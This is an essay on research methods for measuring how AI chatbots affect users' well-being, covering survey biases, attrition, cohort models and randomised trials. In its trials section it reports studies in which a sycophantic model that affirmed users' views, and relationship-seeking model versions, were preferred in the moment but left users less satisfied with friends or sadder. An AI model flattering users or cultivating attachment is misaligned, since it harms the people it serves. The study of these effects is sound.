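Levitt's coin-toss calculation can be used as another check here. Personalisation raised advice-following by 4.1 percentage points and well-being by 0.05 standard deviations. If personalisation had improved well-being only by getting more people to follow the advice, each extra follower would have gained about 0.05/0.041, or 1.2 standard deviations, which is far too much to expect from advice given in a 20-minute chat. Personalisation probably affected well-being in some other way, for instance by making people feel understood, or else the two small estimates are mostly noise.

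### Faulty memories and the wish to please

Even people who answer honestly can be wrong about what they did. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, asked 52 people to rank the ways they used AI for personal questions, then had a model classify their uploaded chat histories. Only 12 had correctly named their most frequent kind of request. As a group, they ranked asking the AI to make a decision third, though it was the most common request in the histories. Some of the mismatch may arise because participants and the model understood the categories differently. But 92% of participants agreed afterwards that the report on their histories was accurate, and many were surprised by it.

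People can also remember things that never happened. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 150 of the 509 people in the control group reported having seen a label that identified the chatbot as AI, although the researchers had shown them none. Nearly all of them knew that they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have inferred that there had been a label. A user who took a job might likewise wrongly remember that the assistant recommended it.

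These are memories of habits and small details, and people are much less likely to forget that they resigned from a job. A follow-up survey is therefore more reliable when it asks about distinct events with dates, such as "Did you see a doctor?", than when it asks "Have you been taking your health more seriously?"

Users may also answer inaccurately to please the researchers (demand effects) or to look good (social desirability bias). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants may have reported both following the advice and feeling better because they believed the study expected it. The two answers would then be correlated even if the advice did nothing. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an American college, only about 25% of the students who used AI reported using it to write essays. The rest may have been reluctant to use it that way, or embarrassed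 to admit that they had.

The problem has limits, since students' reports of how they used AI in the same survey broadly matched the patterns in studies of chat logs. But they matched on which uses were common, so students could still have under-reported the less respectable ones.

A control group removes these errors only if both groups make them equally. In the British trial, a man who had discussed his drinking may have felt more pressure to report that he had followed the advice than a man who had discussed watercolours. This could explain part of the 16-point gap, and the trial has no record of behaviour to check the answers against. Neutral wording and making "no" an easy answer both help. It is probably also better if the assistant doesn't conduct the survey, since some people will be polite to it about its advice.

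### When people change their standards

Even if a person answers honestly and remembers perfectly, her answers can mislead if the meaning of her rating changes between two surveys. Researchers call this change response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the term to work by Howard and colleagues in 1979 on a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, yet in interviews they described the programme as beneficial. Howard and colleagues proposed that participants had learned what dogmatism looks like and now judged themselves by a stricter standard.

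*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes three forms:

- In recalibration, the numbers on the scale change meaning. After a month with a truly dreadful manager, the woman might give her old job a 6 instead of a 4.
- In reprioritisation, different things come to matter. She might now care less about pay and more about getting home by six.
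- In reconceptualisation, the idea itself changes. "A good career" might once have meant promotion and now mean work she isn't ashamed of.

The then-test is one way to look for recalibration. At the follow-up, people rate how they are now and then re-rate how they were at the start. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, who rated his pain as 8 before radiation therapy and 5 after it. Comparing the two scores, he decides that the 8 should have been a 6. By his present standard, his pain has fallen by one point, not three.

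The then-test depends on memory, and someone who believes that a treatment worked may remember the past as worse than it was. It makes most sense as an extra question alongside a real baseline. Researchers can also show people both of their ratings and ask them to explain the change, as Bill's clinician does.

Response shift may affect some groups more than others, which would make it a bigger problem. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration made depression after treatment look worse than it was, hiding some of the improvement. The shift was larger after psychotherapy than after medication. Psychotherapy teaches people to notice their own states, and a chatbot that encourages reflection might do the same. If so, a survey could underrate the chatbot that helped most. The direction isn't predictable, though, since a study of 320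 adolescents found a shift the other way.

Something similar could happen with questions about AI use. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser tool that flagged flattery, overconfidence and other problems in replies. After two weeks, nearly all reported being more aware of such harms, and one wrote that chatbots "may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought." A person who has learned this might rate herself as less careful than she did before, even if she now checks more answers. Counting how many of the last five answers she checked would avoid the problem, because a count means the same thing both times.

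### What missing replies can hide

A company sends a follow-up survey to 1,000 users. Of the 400 who reply, 280 (70%) report that the advice helped. The true share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 28%, if the advice helped none of the 600 who didn't reply, to 88%, if it helped all of them. The survey alone can't narrow that range.

If a share r of people reply and a share p of those report a benefit, the true share lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The width of the range is the share who didn't reply. With 95% retention, 950 of 1,000 people reply. If 665 of them (70%) report a benefit, the true share lies between 66.5% and 71.5%. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* had a response rate of 18.6%, with 53 usable replies from 285 invitations. At that rate, the same 70% would leave a range from 13% to 94%. These ranges assume that the replies are accurate.

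The same arithmetic applies to a difference between groups. In the British trial, 5% of each group was missing, so the share who would have reported following personal advice lies between 71.8% and 76.8%, and the share for hobby advice between 56.5% and 61.5%. Because retention was so high, a gap of about 10 percentage points would remain even if the missing answers narrowed it as much as possible. The 4.1-point advantage from personalisation is less robust, and in the worst case it would become a disadvantage of about one point.

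The worst case is usually far-fetched, since it requires that everyone missing from one group benefited and no one missing from the other did. Researchers can narrow the range by making a milder assumption, as long as they state it. For example, if between 50% and 80% of the 600 users who didn't reply benefited, the share of all users who benefited is between 58% and 76%.

The company would do better to pick 100 of the 600 silent users at random and offer them much more money to answer. If 80 do, and half of them report a benefit, those 80 represent 480 of the silent users, of whom about 240 benefited. Only 120 users are then unaccounted for, and the range narrows to between 52% and 64%, give or take about five points because 80 is a small sample. In this example, the original figure of 70% was too high.

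Comparing people who reply with people who don't is easier but less conclusive. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) recontacted 767 ChatGPT users for further data, and 425 provided it. Those 425 had used ChatGPT about as often as the others, with a median of 0.252 conversations a day against 0.259. In *Meeting Effectiveness and Inclusiveness in Remote Collaboration* (2021), a company survey with a 27% response rate, the meetings that employees described differed from the company's meetings as a whole on measures such as the use of video. Even groups that match closely on past use may not have fared equally well after taking advice. Someone whose new job has gone badly, for example, may be less likely to answer a survey, however often she used the assistant before.

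### Prompts inside the product

A company can question users in the assistant itself instead of emailing them. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed users of ChatGPT's voice mode a pop-up with 11 multiple-choice questions and received 4,076 replies, which it linked to users' internal IDs. Anthropic also used a pop-up to reach people for Interviewer, a version of Claude that conducts research interviews, according to Dataconomy's *Anthropic launches Interviewer bot to quiz users on AI usage* (2025).

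Such prompts can bring in very large samples. The Decoder's *Claude survey* reports answers from 81,000 Claude users, but also warns of a significant bias in the sample. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (Duan, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the error from non-response as (1 − r)(μₙ − μᵣ), where r is the response rate and μₙ and μᵣ are the average answers of people who don't reply and people who do. The formula doesn't include the number of replies, so a larger sample doesn't reduce this error on its own. If 1% of users answer, and the rest are 10 percentage points less likely to have benefited, the survey overstates the share of users who benefited by 9.9 points, whether it gets 80 replies or 81,000.

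On LinkedIn, the professional network, about 0.6% of members answered a survey inside the mobile app. In the United States, 0.96% of members who were actively looking for a job replied, against 0.16% of other members. Job-seekers' score, the percentage of enthusiastic users minus the percentage of unhappy ones, was also 22 points higher. If job-seekers made up half of all members, they would be 86% of the people replying, and the overall score would be about 8 points too high.

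LinkedIn corrected for this by grouping members by job-seeking status and activity level, then weighting each group's answers by its share of all members. This lowered the American score by 6.5 points and the German score by 10.9. An AI company could do the same, since Anthropic collects account data along with interview answers. However, weighting corrects only for differences the company can observe, so it won't help if users who regret their decision are less likely to answer than equally active users who don't.

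Surveying a random sample of conversations overrepresents heavy users among the people invited to respond. If a company surveys a random 1% of conversations about job offers, someone who has ten such conversations is nearly ten times as likely to get the survey as someone who has one. For its email surveys, LinkedIn made members eligible only the first time they took an action in a given month, and left at least 30 days between surveys to the same person. Surveys inside the app temporarily reduced other activity there, so a company has its own reasons to limit them.

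Rationing and weighting can't reach people who have left. OpenAI's pop-up appeared only on the web, although voice mode had started out on phones, so people who used ChatGPT only on their phones never saw it. The gap is worse for delayed outcomes. If a user took a bad job on the assistant's advice and stopped using the assistant because of it, she won't see a later pop-up, and those who do will mostly be people who were satisfied enough to come back. A pop-up is therefore a good way to recruit people and collect a baseline when they first ask for advice, but the follow-up should go to an email address or phone number that still works after they stop using the assistant.

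## Following the same users for months

A survey three weeks after a conversation would miss someone who gradually stops seeing her friends over a year. To detect changes like that, researchers need a cohort, a group of people they measure repeatedly without assigning anyone to a treatment.

Repeated surveys also show the order of events. If a woman's loneliness rises between January and May, and her chatbot use rises only after May, the extra use can't have caused that rise in loneliness. A cohort also includes people who have stopped using the product, if researchers can reach them outside it.

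But order alone doesn't establish cause. Suppose her partner moves out in March, she starts talking to a chatbot in April, and she is at her loneliest in June. The breakup may have caused both the chatbot use and the loneliness.

### The cross-lagged model

Researchers often analyse cohorts with a cross-lagged model, which tests both directions at once. Let U₁ and U₂ be a person's chatbot use at two surveys, and W₁ and W₂ her well-being. The model has two equations:

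W₂ = a·W₁ + b·U₁ + error

U₂ = c·U₁ + d·W₁ + error

Most studies add controls such as age and gender. A negative coefficient b means that, among people who started with the same well-being, the heavier users tended to be worse off later. A negative d means that, among people who started with the same use, the unhappier ones tended to use chatbots more later. If both are negative, unhappiness and use may each increase the other.

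Controlling for W₁ doesn't fully remove stable differences between people, because one survey is an imperfect measure of how someone usually feels. Suppose people who are usually unhappy also tend to use chatbots more, but neither affects the other. If a heavy user and a light user report the same well-being in the first survey, the heavy user is more likely to be a usually unhappy person having a good month, so her score will probably be lower next time. The model then gives a negative b even though chatbot use had no effect on well-being.

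This error can be as large as the effects researchers are looking for. In *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour*, a study of adolescents, stable differences between people made up about two thirds of the variation in each measure. Suppose the same holds for chatbot use and well-being, that the stable parts correlate at −0.5, and that use has no effect on well-being. Use and well-being then correlate at −1/3, whether they are measured in the same survey or different ones, and well-being in one survey correlates with well-being in another at 2/3. The estimate of b is (−1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3)/(1 − 1/9), or −0.125, so each extra standard deviation of use would appear to lower well-being by an eighth of a standard deviation.

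The random-intercept cross-lagged model deals with this by estimating a separate long-run average for each person and applying the two equations only to her departures from it. It tests whether a person who uses a chatbot more than she usually does is less happy than she usually is at the next survey. *Changes in Size and Interpretation of Parameter Estimates in Within-Person Models* explains that this adjusts for all stable differences between people that have a constant influence, including unmeasured ones. The model needs at least three surveys. As *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* points out, it can't remove confounders that change over time, so the breakup in March would still be a problem.

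Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, applied this model to 387 students of Chinese language and literature, whom they surveyed four times in an academic year. Students who were less confident than usual in their creative writing at one survey tended to rely on AI more than usual at the next (a coefficient of −0.28). The coefficient for the effect of reliance on later confidence was −0.09 and not statistically significant. But the study had only a 53% chance of detecting an effect that small, so Du and Yu leave open whether relying on AI also erodes confidence.

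### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, romantic partners and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them (37.1%) answered a second survey, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots.

Both surveys included six well-being questions, on life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging. The researchers also measured how intensively people used chatbots (with seven questions on daily time, routine and attachment), whether they used them for companionship, and how freely they confided in them. The second survey also measured how much time people spent with others in person.

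The results were similar for all three measures of use. These are the estimates for intensity, in standard deviations:

| Link | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier well-being and later well-being | 0.75 |
| Earlier intensity and later intensity | 0.42 |
| Later intensity and later well-being | −0.08 (95% interval −0.14 to −0.01) |
| Earlier intensity and later well-being, with later intensity held constant | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) |
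| Later intensity and later time with people in person | −0.17 |
| Later time with people in person and later well-being | 0.14 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use predicts lower well-being, mainly because people spend less time with others. The evidence that use comes first is thin. The −0.08 association is between use and well-being measured in the same survey, so someone who became unhappy in month ten and turned to Character.AI in month eleven would also contribute to it. The researchers checked this by replacing later use with simulated mixtures of earlier and later use. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave earlier use more weight.

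The study's closest counterpart to b is the direct link plus the link through later use, −0.03 + 0.42 × (−0.08), or about −0.06. Stable differences alone produced an estimate twice that size in the example above, and the study could not separate them out with only two surveys. It also left earlier well-being out of its equations for later use, so it has no estimate of d, the path from unhappiness to use.

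The explanation about time with other people has a similar weakness. Because the researchers asked about it only in the second survey, they couldn't tell whether people had withdrawn from their friends or had seen few friends all along.

The study is more informative about how use develops. People who used chatbots intensively at the start used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers adjusted for whether companionship had been their main purpose. A company that screened only for users who say they want a companion would miss some people who later use chatbots for companionship.

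### Correcting for the people who left

Losing participants between surveys is called attrition. With 63% of the sample missing, the worst-case bounds used earlier for non-response would be too wide to help. Most of the missing people could not be contacted, because about 60% of the original participants had left Prolific, where the researchers had recruited them, and the study had collected no identifying information for reaching them another way. Of the roughly 480 who remained, 439 (about 92%) answered.

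A person one standard deviation happier than average at the start had 27% lower odds of returning for the second survey, and one who used chatbots one standard deviation more intensively had 37% lower odds. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those in the second. The 0.58-point difference does not measure how much people's satisfaction changed, because happier people were more likely to be missing.

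Zhang and colleagues used a Heckman selection correction, which models who returns as well as how they are doing:

A person returns if g·Z + v > 0

W₂ = h·X + e

Z and X are lists of things the researchers measured, g and h are their weights, and v and e stand for everything the researchers didn't measure. If v and e are correlated, some unmeasured reason for returning is also related to later well-being, and an ordinary regression on the people who returned may be biased. Suppose v and e follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with correlation ρ, and v has a standard deviation of 1. Among people who return, the average of e is then ρ·σ·λ, where σ is the standard deviation of e. Here λ is φ(g·Z)/Φ(g·Z), the height of the bell curve at g·Z divided by the area under the curve to the left of g·Z. It is near zero for people who were almost certain to return and large for people who returned though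 they were unlikely to. Researchers estimate g from the full original sample, calculate λ for everyone who returned, and add it to the regression as a control.

The correction depends on the bell-shaped distribution being roughly right. To be credible, it also needs a variable that affects whether people return but is not otherwise connected to their later well-being. Without one, λ is a nonlinear function of variables already in the regression, and the estimate depends heavily on that function's exact shape.

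The best candidate in this study is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, since each extra standard deviation doubled the odds of returning. It is a reasonable choice, but people who do many paid surveys may be short of work or spend more time alone, and either could affect their well-being. The coefficient on λ was about 0.01 for well-being, which suggests little bias if the assumptions hold. For time with other people it was 0.18, so the people predicted to be most likely to return spent less time with others. This could mean that frequent survey-takers do see fewer people.

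### Does loneliness come before chatbot use or after it?

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year to see whether using AI for companionship predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts that use. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% reported using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

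Whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness depended on the measure of loneliness. People who reported more emotional isolation on a single question used chatbots more four months later, and people whose use had increased reported more isolation four months after that. Lower scores on a broader scale of social connection also predicted more chatbot use, but more use did not significantly predict lower scores.

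Folk and Dunn describe the broader scale as more stable, which may make it slow to register a real change. A single question can pick up a passing mood, so it isn't clear which result to trust. Folk and Dunn also call their analyses exploratory. They asked about breakups, moves and other major events, which could have been confounders. Breakups were followed by lower social connection but not by more chatbot use, so breakups probably don't explain the link, though smaller troubles might.

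Other cohorts also provide more evidence that distress leads to AI use than that use leads to distress. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study in China in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Du and Yu's result on confidence fits this pattern. As in their study, an effect in the other direction may have been harder to detect.

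Some effects may also offset each other. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely. They were also more anxious about social situations, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness.

### Joining a survey to usage logs

These cohorts relied on people's own reports of how much they used chatbots, but a company can use its logs instead. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI ran 25 automated classifiers on transcripts of users' voice conversations, in addition to the pop-up survey described earlier. The classifiers checked for signs such as loneliness, requests for support and pet names. OpenAI kept only the resulting labels, and no employee read the conversations.

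The study compared a random sample of voice users with a group of heavy users. Anyone among the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages on a given day joined the heavy group and stayed in it. Including heavy users helped because emotional use was rare. Even among them, most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. A random sample would have contained very few such people.

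The classifiers required users to have more than 80% of their conversations in English, and only about 400 of the 4,076 people who answered the survey did. Among them, people who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend had more conversations with signs of affection and support-seeking. This is good evidence that the classifiers detect something users recognise in themselves, but it isn't evidence of an effect on well-being, because the survey ran only once and mostly asked how people saw ChatGPT.

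OpenAI also followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months using only the logs. For each user active on at least 14 days, the researchers fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each classifier. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small group's rose. The researchers could not tell whether a rise came from the model or from something in the person's life. Some of the falls may simply reflect a return to normal use, since people joined the group on an exceptionally busy day.

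A second survey would have shown whether the people with rising lines had become lonelier. OpenAI and MIT did measure loneliness repeatedly in a four-week randomised trial, but the participants were different people.

### Earnings from official records

Researchers may be able to get outcomes such as pay from existing records instead of asking users. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys on chatbot use at work to Danish administrative records of monthly earnings, hours and occupation. For the latest survey, in late 2024, they invited 115,000 workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, software developers and office clerks, and received about 25,000 usable replies.

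The survey's response rate was only 22%, which would normally be a serious problem, but the records also cover people who didn't respond. Humlum and Vestergaard could therefore check that respondents resembled the whole population in age, earnings and wealth. They also randomly varied the incentive for taking part, to see whether people who needed more persuasion gave different results. The records supplied respondents' earnings for years before and after ChatGPT's launch, so people could not drop out once they had answered the survey.

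In a simple comparison, chatbot users looked better off. Those whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. But both gaps already existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences calculation:

effect = (users' earnings after − before) − (non-users' earnings after − before)

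If users earned 9% more than non-users both before and after the launch, the estimated effect is zero. The study found an effect of about zero and could rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2% after two years. It detected no gain even among people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day. Most workers also reported that chatbots had not changed their pay, which matches the records. But anyone who took the reports of time saved as a sign of higher earnings would have been misled.

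The calculation assumes that the two groups' earnings would have changed by the same amount without chatbots. Researchers can use years of earlier records to test whether the groups' earnings had been growing at the same rate. Users' earnings had been growing slightly faster before the launch, and the 2% limit comes from an analysis that adjusts for this.

Chatbot users changed occupation more often. By December 2024, their working time in their newest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job relative to non-users. Chatbots may have helped them move, or people who had just moved may have found chatbots especially useful. The survey did not record exactly when each person started using chatbots, so researchers could not tell which came first, even with excellent records of occupation changes.

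### What would make a cohort more convincing

A better cohort study would enrol people before they first use the product. Zhang and colleagues required at least a month on Character.AI, and half of their participants had been there for more than a year. The study therefore missed anyone who tried it, felt worse and left within weeks, and its baseline already included any effects of earlier use on those who stayed.

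Earlier use can also affect how people see a new chatbot. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot, and the two sets of views began to converge in the third week. People who have never used any chatbot are becoming rare and atypical, so a practical alternative to recruiting them is to enrol people before they first try a particular kind of product, such as a companion app.

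Frequent surveys early on would also help catch a change that happens within three weeks. One possible schedule is a survey before first use, then at two weeks, one month, three months, six months and a year. That would give the random-intercept model enough data. *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* reports that the model can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four surveys. The questions should stay the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues changed their question about companionship between surveys, which made the answers harder to compare.

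To trace dropouts, researchers can again offer a random sample of them more money to answer. If the study lasts a year or more, researchers also need a second way to contact each participant, in case people leave the recruitment site, as so many left Prolific.

Even a cohort with all of this would face confounders that change over time. A natural experiment can help, because an outside event changes who can use a product for reasons unrelated to how users are doing. On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compared the work of software developers in Italy with that of similar developers in France or Portugal before, during and after the ban. Developers lost access because they were in Italy, not because they were lonely or behind on a project. Some Italians may have got around the ban, which would make its effect look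 smaller. The ban also lasted only about four weeks, so researchers can't learn much from it about effects that take a year.

Sudden model changes are harder to interpret. In August 2025, OpenAI switched ChatGPT's default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after a severe backlash, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The switch reached everyone at about the same time, so researchers had no unaffected group of ChatGPT users for comparison. They could compare people who had relied heavily on GPT-4o with people who had barely used it, but those groups also differ in other ways.

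Losing a model can also hurt people whom the model was not helping. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research on Replika, a companion app that removed erotic role-play. Some users mourned and their mental health worsened, although the companion was still there. Someone who gives up cigarettes may also feel worse for weeks, so a drop in well-being just after a removal is weak evidence that the product had been good for people. Surveys several months later would be more informative. Advance warning also matters, because other research described in the paper found that it reduced feelings of loss, and people who know a model will be removed may start to adjust beforehand.

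*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) notes that little research exists on the sudden removal of one model from a general-purpose service. Such removals are hard to study partly because researchers rarely learn of them in time to collect a baseline. A study that already surveys the same users every month would have one.

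## Randomised trials with recruited participants

Random assignment avoids the confounding that limits cohort studies. Researchers usually run randomised trials of chatbots with people they recruit and pay.

What a trial measures depends on what the researchers randomise. Randomising the assistant's behaviour shows which version is better for the people who use it. Randomising the topic or the mode of conversation, such as text or voice, shows whether some ways of using the same assistant are better than others. Randomising access shows whether people are better off with an assistant than without one.

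### The assistant's behaviour

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, tested sycophancy over three weeks with 1,364 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups discussed personal problems with GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and a fourth group had no sessions. The model affirmed whatever users thought in one group, challenged it in another, and was neutral in the third. Because GPT-4o tends to agree with people by default, the researchers used a second call to the model to remove any remaining validation from the neutral replies. They also chose topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

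These are the differences between the sycophantic and the neutral groups:

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | −0.20 |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | −0.19 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 (not significant) |
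| Intellectual humility | 0.01 (not significant) |

On the original seven-point scale, average social satisfaction was 5.51 with the sycophantic version and 5.70 with the neutral one. But in immediate ratings, people found the sycophantic conversations more helpful and felt better after them. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three versions, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A company that chose by immediate preference would pick the version that left people slightly less happy with their friends.

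People who used the sycophantic version saw others as much as before, so they seem to have enjoyed their company less. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that these people were comparing their friends with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt more understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The smaller gap fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers randomised which chatbot people used, not how understood they felt.

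Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, enrolled 2,028 British adults in a four-week trial that varied how strongly a model's replies encouraged friendship with the user. They made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, using a steering vector. This is a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

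In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Over the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were also about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended. Their emotional health was no better, with an estimated difference of 0.00 standard deviations and a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. A rating after one conversation would therefore have overstated the difference in engagement a month later, and it would not have shown the sadness.

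Google DeepMind's trial of personalisation, *Tailored to you*, lasted only five days. Its 992 participants discussed their relationships each day with one of three chatbots. The first knew nothing about them, the second received summaries of their earlier conversations, and the third received a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt to the chatbot (0.03 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.08 for the questionnaire version), or to whether they regretted what they had told it. Closeness rose from day to day in all three groups. Repeated conversation may have caused this, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot.

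At the end, comfort with asking a human expert for advice, relative to asking a chatbot, was 0.29 standard deviations higher among people who had used the questionnaire version than in the control group. The memory version had no such effect, so a company that tested only one kind of personalisation could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

After the first session, people were also less willing to take advice from either personalised chatbot than from the control version, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.41 for the questionnaire version. But the memory version had no memories on the first day, so it differed from the control version only in its instructions, which told it how to personalise its replies. Unless the result was due to chance, the wording of those instructions made people less willing to take its advice. A trial measures the combined effect of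 everything that differs between two versions, including differences the researchers consider incidental.

### The mode and topic of conversation

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT mentioned earlier. Its 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. In the updated version of the paper, the assigned conditions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes.

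The second finding isn't causal evidence, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the researchers set only a minimum time and participants chose how much longer to talk. Suppose one participant in five has a bad month for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. These people become half a standard deviation lonelier and chat for 20 minutes a day, while everyone else chats for five. By the end of the month, the heavy users are half a standard deviation lonelier than the light users, even though chatting had no effect on anyone. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day wouldn't help, because the bad month had not yet begun. To measure the effect of longer use, researchers would have to randomise how long people chat, for instance by capping daily minutes for a randomly chosen group.

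The null result for the assigned conditions can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier, because everyone in the trial used it. With about 330 people per topic, the trial could also have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between topics.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same trial and found that the topic did affect whom participants would choose to talk to about a personal issue. Participants answered separately about AI and about people, so they could pick both.

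| Assigned topic | Would choose AI (before, after) | Would choose a person (before, after) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

A month of personal conversations seems to have made people more willing to confide in an AI, while a month of conversations about other things did not. The trial measured stated preferences and did not record whether anyone later confided less in friends.

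Before the conversations began, however, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group. If the groups were of equal size, randomisation would produce a gap that large by chance in only about one in a thousand trials. One possible reason is that the researchers analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, excluding those who missed daily tasks, sent few messages, or typed when they were supposed to talk. If the personal prompts drove away people who disliked telling a machine about their private lives, those who remained in that group would have been keener on AI from the start. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, which reduces this problem but does not correct for any difference between the groups in how readily the remaining people change their minds.

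### Chosen and assigned use

Trials assign some people to conversations they would never have started. In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. Around two thirds chose the AI. Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their preference.

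Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it rated their chat higher for empathy, enjoyment, satisfaction and wish to continue than those who got a human. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI gave significantly higher ratings only for satisfaction. An automated judge rated the AI's replies equally empathetic in both groups, so the replies were probably similar and people reacted to them differently.

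A trial that ignored these preferences would report the average effect across the two groups. Suppose AI support improves scores by 1 point for people who want it and 0.1 points for people who don't, and two thirds of participants want it. The trial would report an improvement of 0.7 points. That is too low for a company interested in people who choose to use its app, and much too high for a health service considering replacing a helpline whose callers want a human. Researchers can easily avoid the problem by asking for each person's preference before they randomise, then reporting the effect for each group.

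After the conversation, 70.1% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a human. The shift towards AI also occurred among people who had first asked for a human. A company that measures only how much its current users like its assistant may therefore be partly measuring an effect of having used it.

### Access to an assistant

To find out whether people are better off with an assistant, researchers can give one to people who don't use one. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned some of their 183 participants to use a companion chatbot. As fewer people remain who have never used a chatbot, it becomes more practical to take the assistant away from people who already use one.

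Zhao and colleagues did this in the deactivation experiment described earlier, which compared a fourteen-day break with a one-day break. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The one-day group also had a task and a payment, so the two groups' experiences were more alike than if one group had carried on as usual.

Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the fourteen-day group was 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group, compared with the 0.10 reported earlier for the break itself. The group also reported seeing more people in person (0.18), with no significant change in how long they worked. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked an AI for, such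 as a recipe.

The groups differed in pay as well as access to AI. People who complied for fourteen days earned an $80 bonus, and those who complied for one day earned $5.71. The larger bonus may have made some people happier. It probably also kept more people in the study, since 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the break, compared with 74% of the one-day group.

The uneven drop-out may have exaggerated the effect but probably doesn't account for all of it, based on a rough calculation. Suppose the extra 12% stayed only because of the money. They would make up about 13.5% of the people left in the fourteen-day group. For them to create a difference of 0.10 on their own, their loneliness would need to have fallen by about 0.74 standard deviations more than other people's (0.10/0.135), which seems unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted the data to correct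 for drop-out and got similar estimates.

### What a break says about design

The deactivation result suggests that these people would be a little less lonely if they took a break from AI, but it doesn't show that their assistant was badly designed. Perhaps any tool that answers questions well makes people ask each other less often, whether its tone is blunt or warm. A pocket calculator could produce the same result if people used to ask their neighbours for help with sums.

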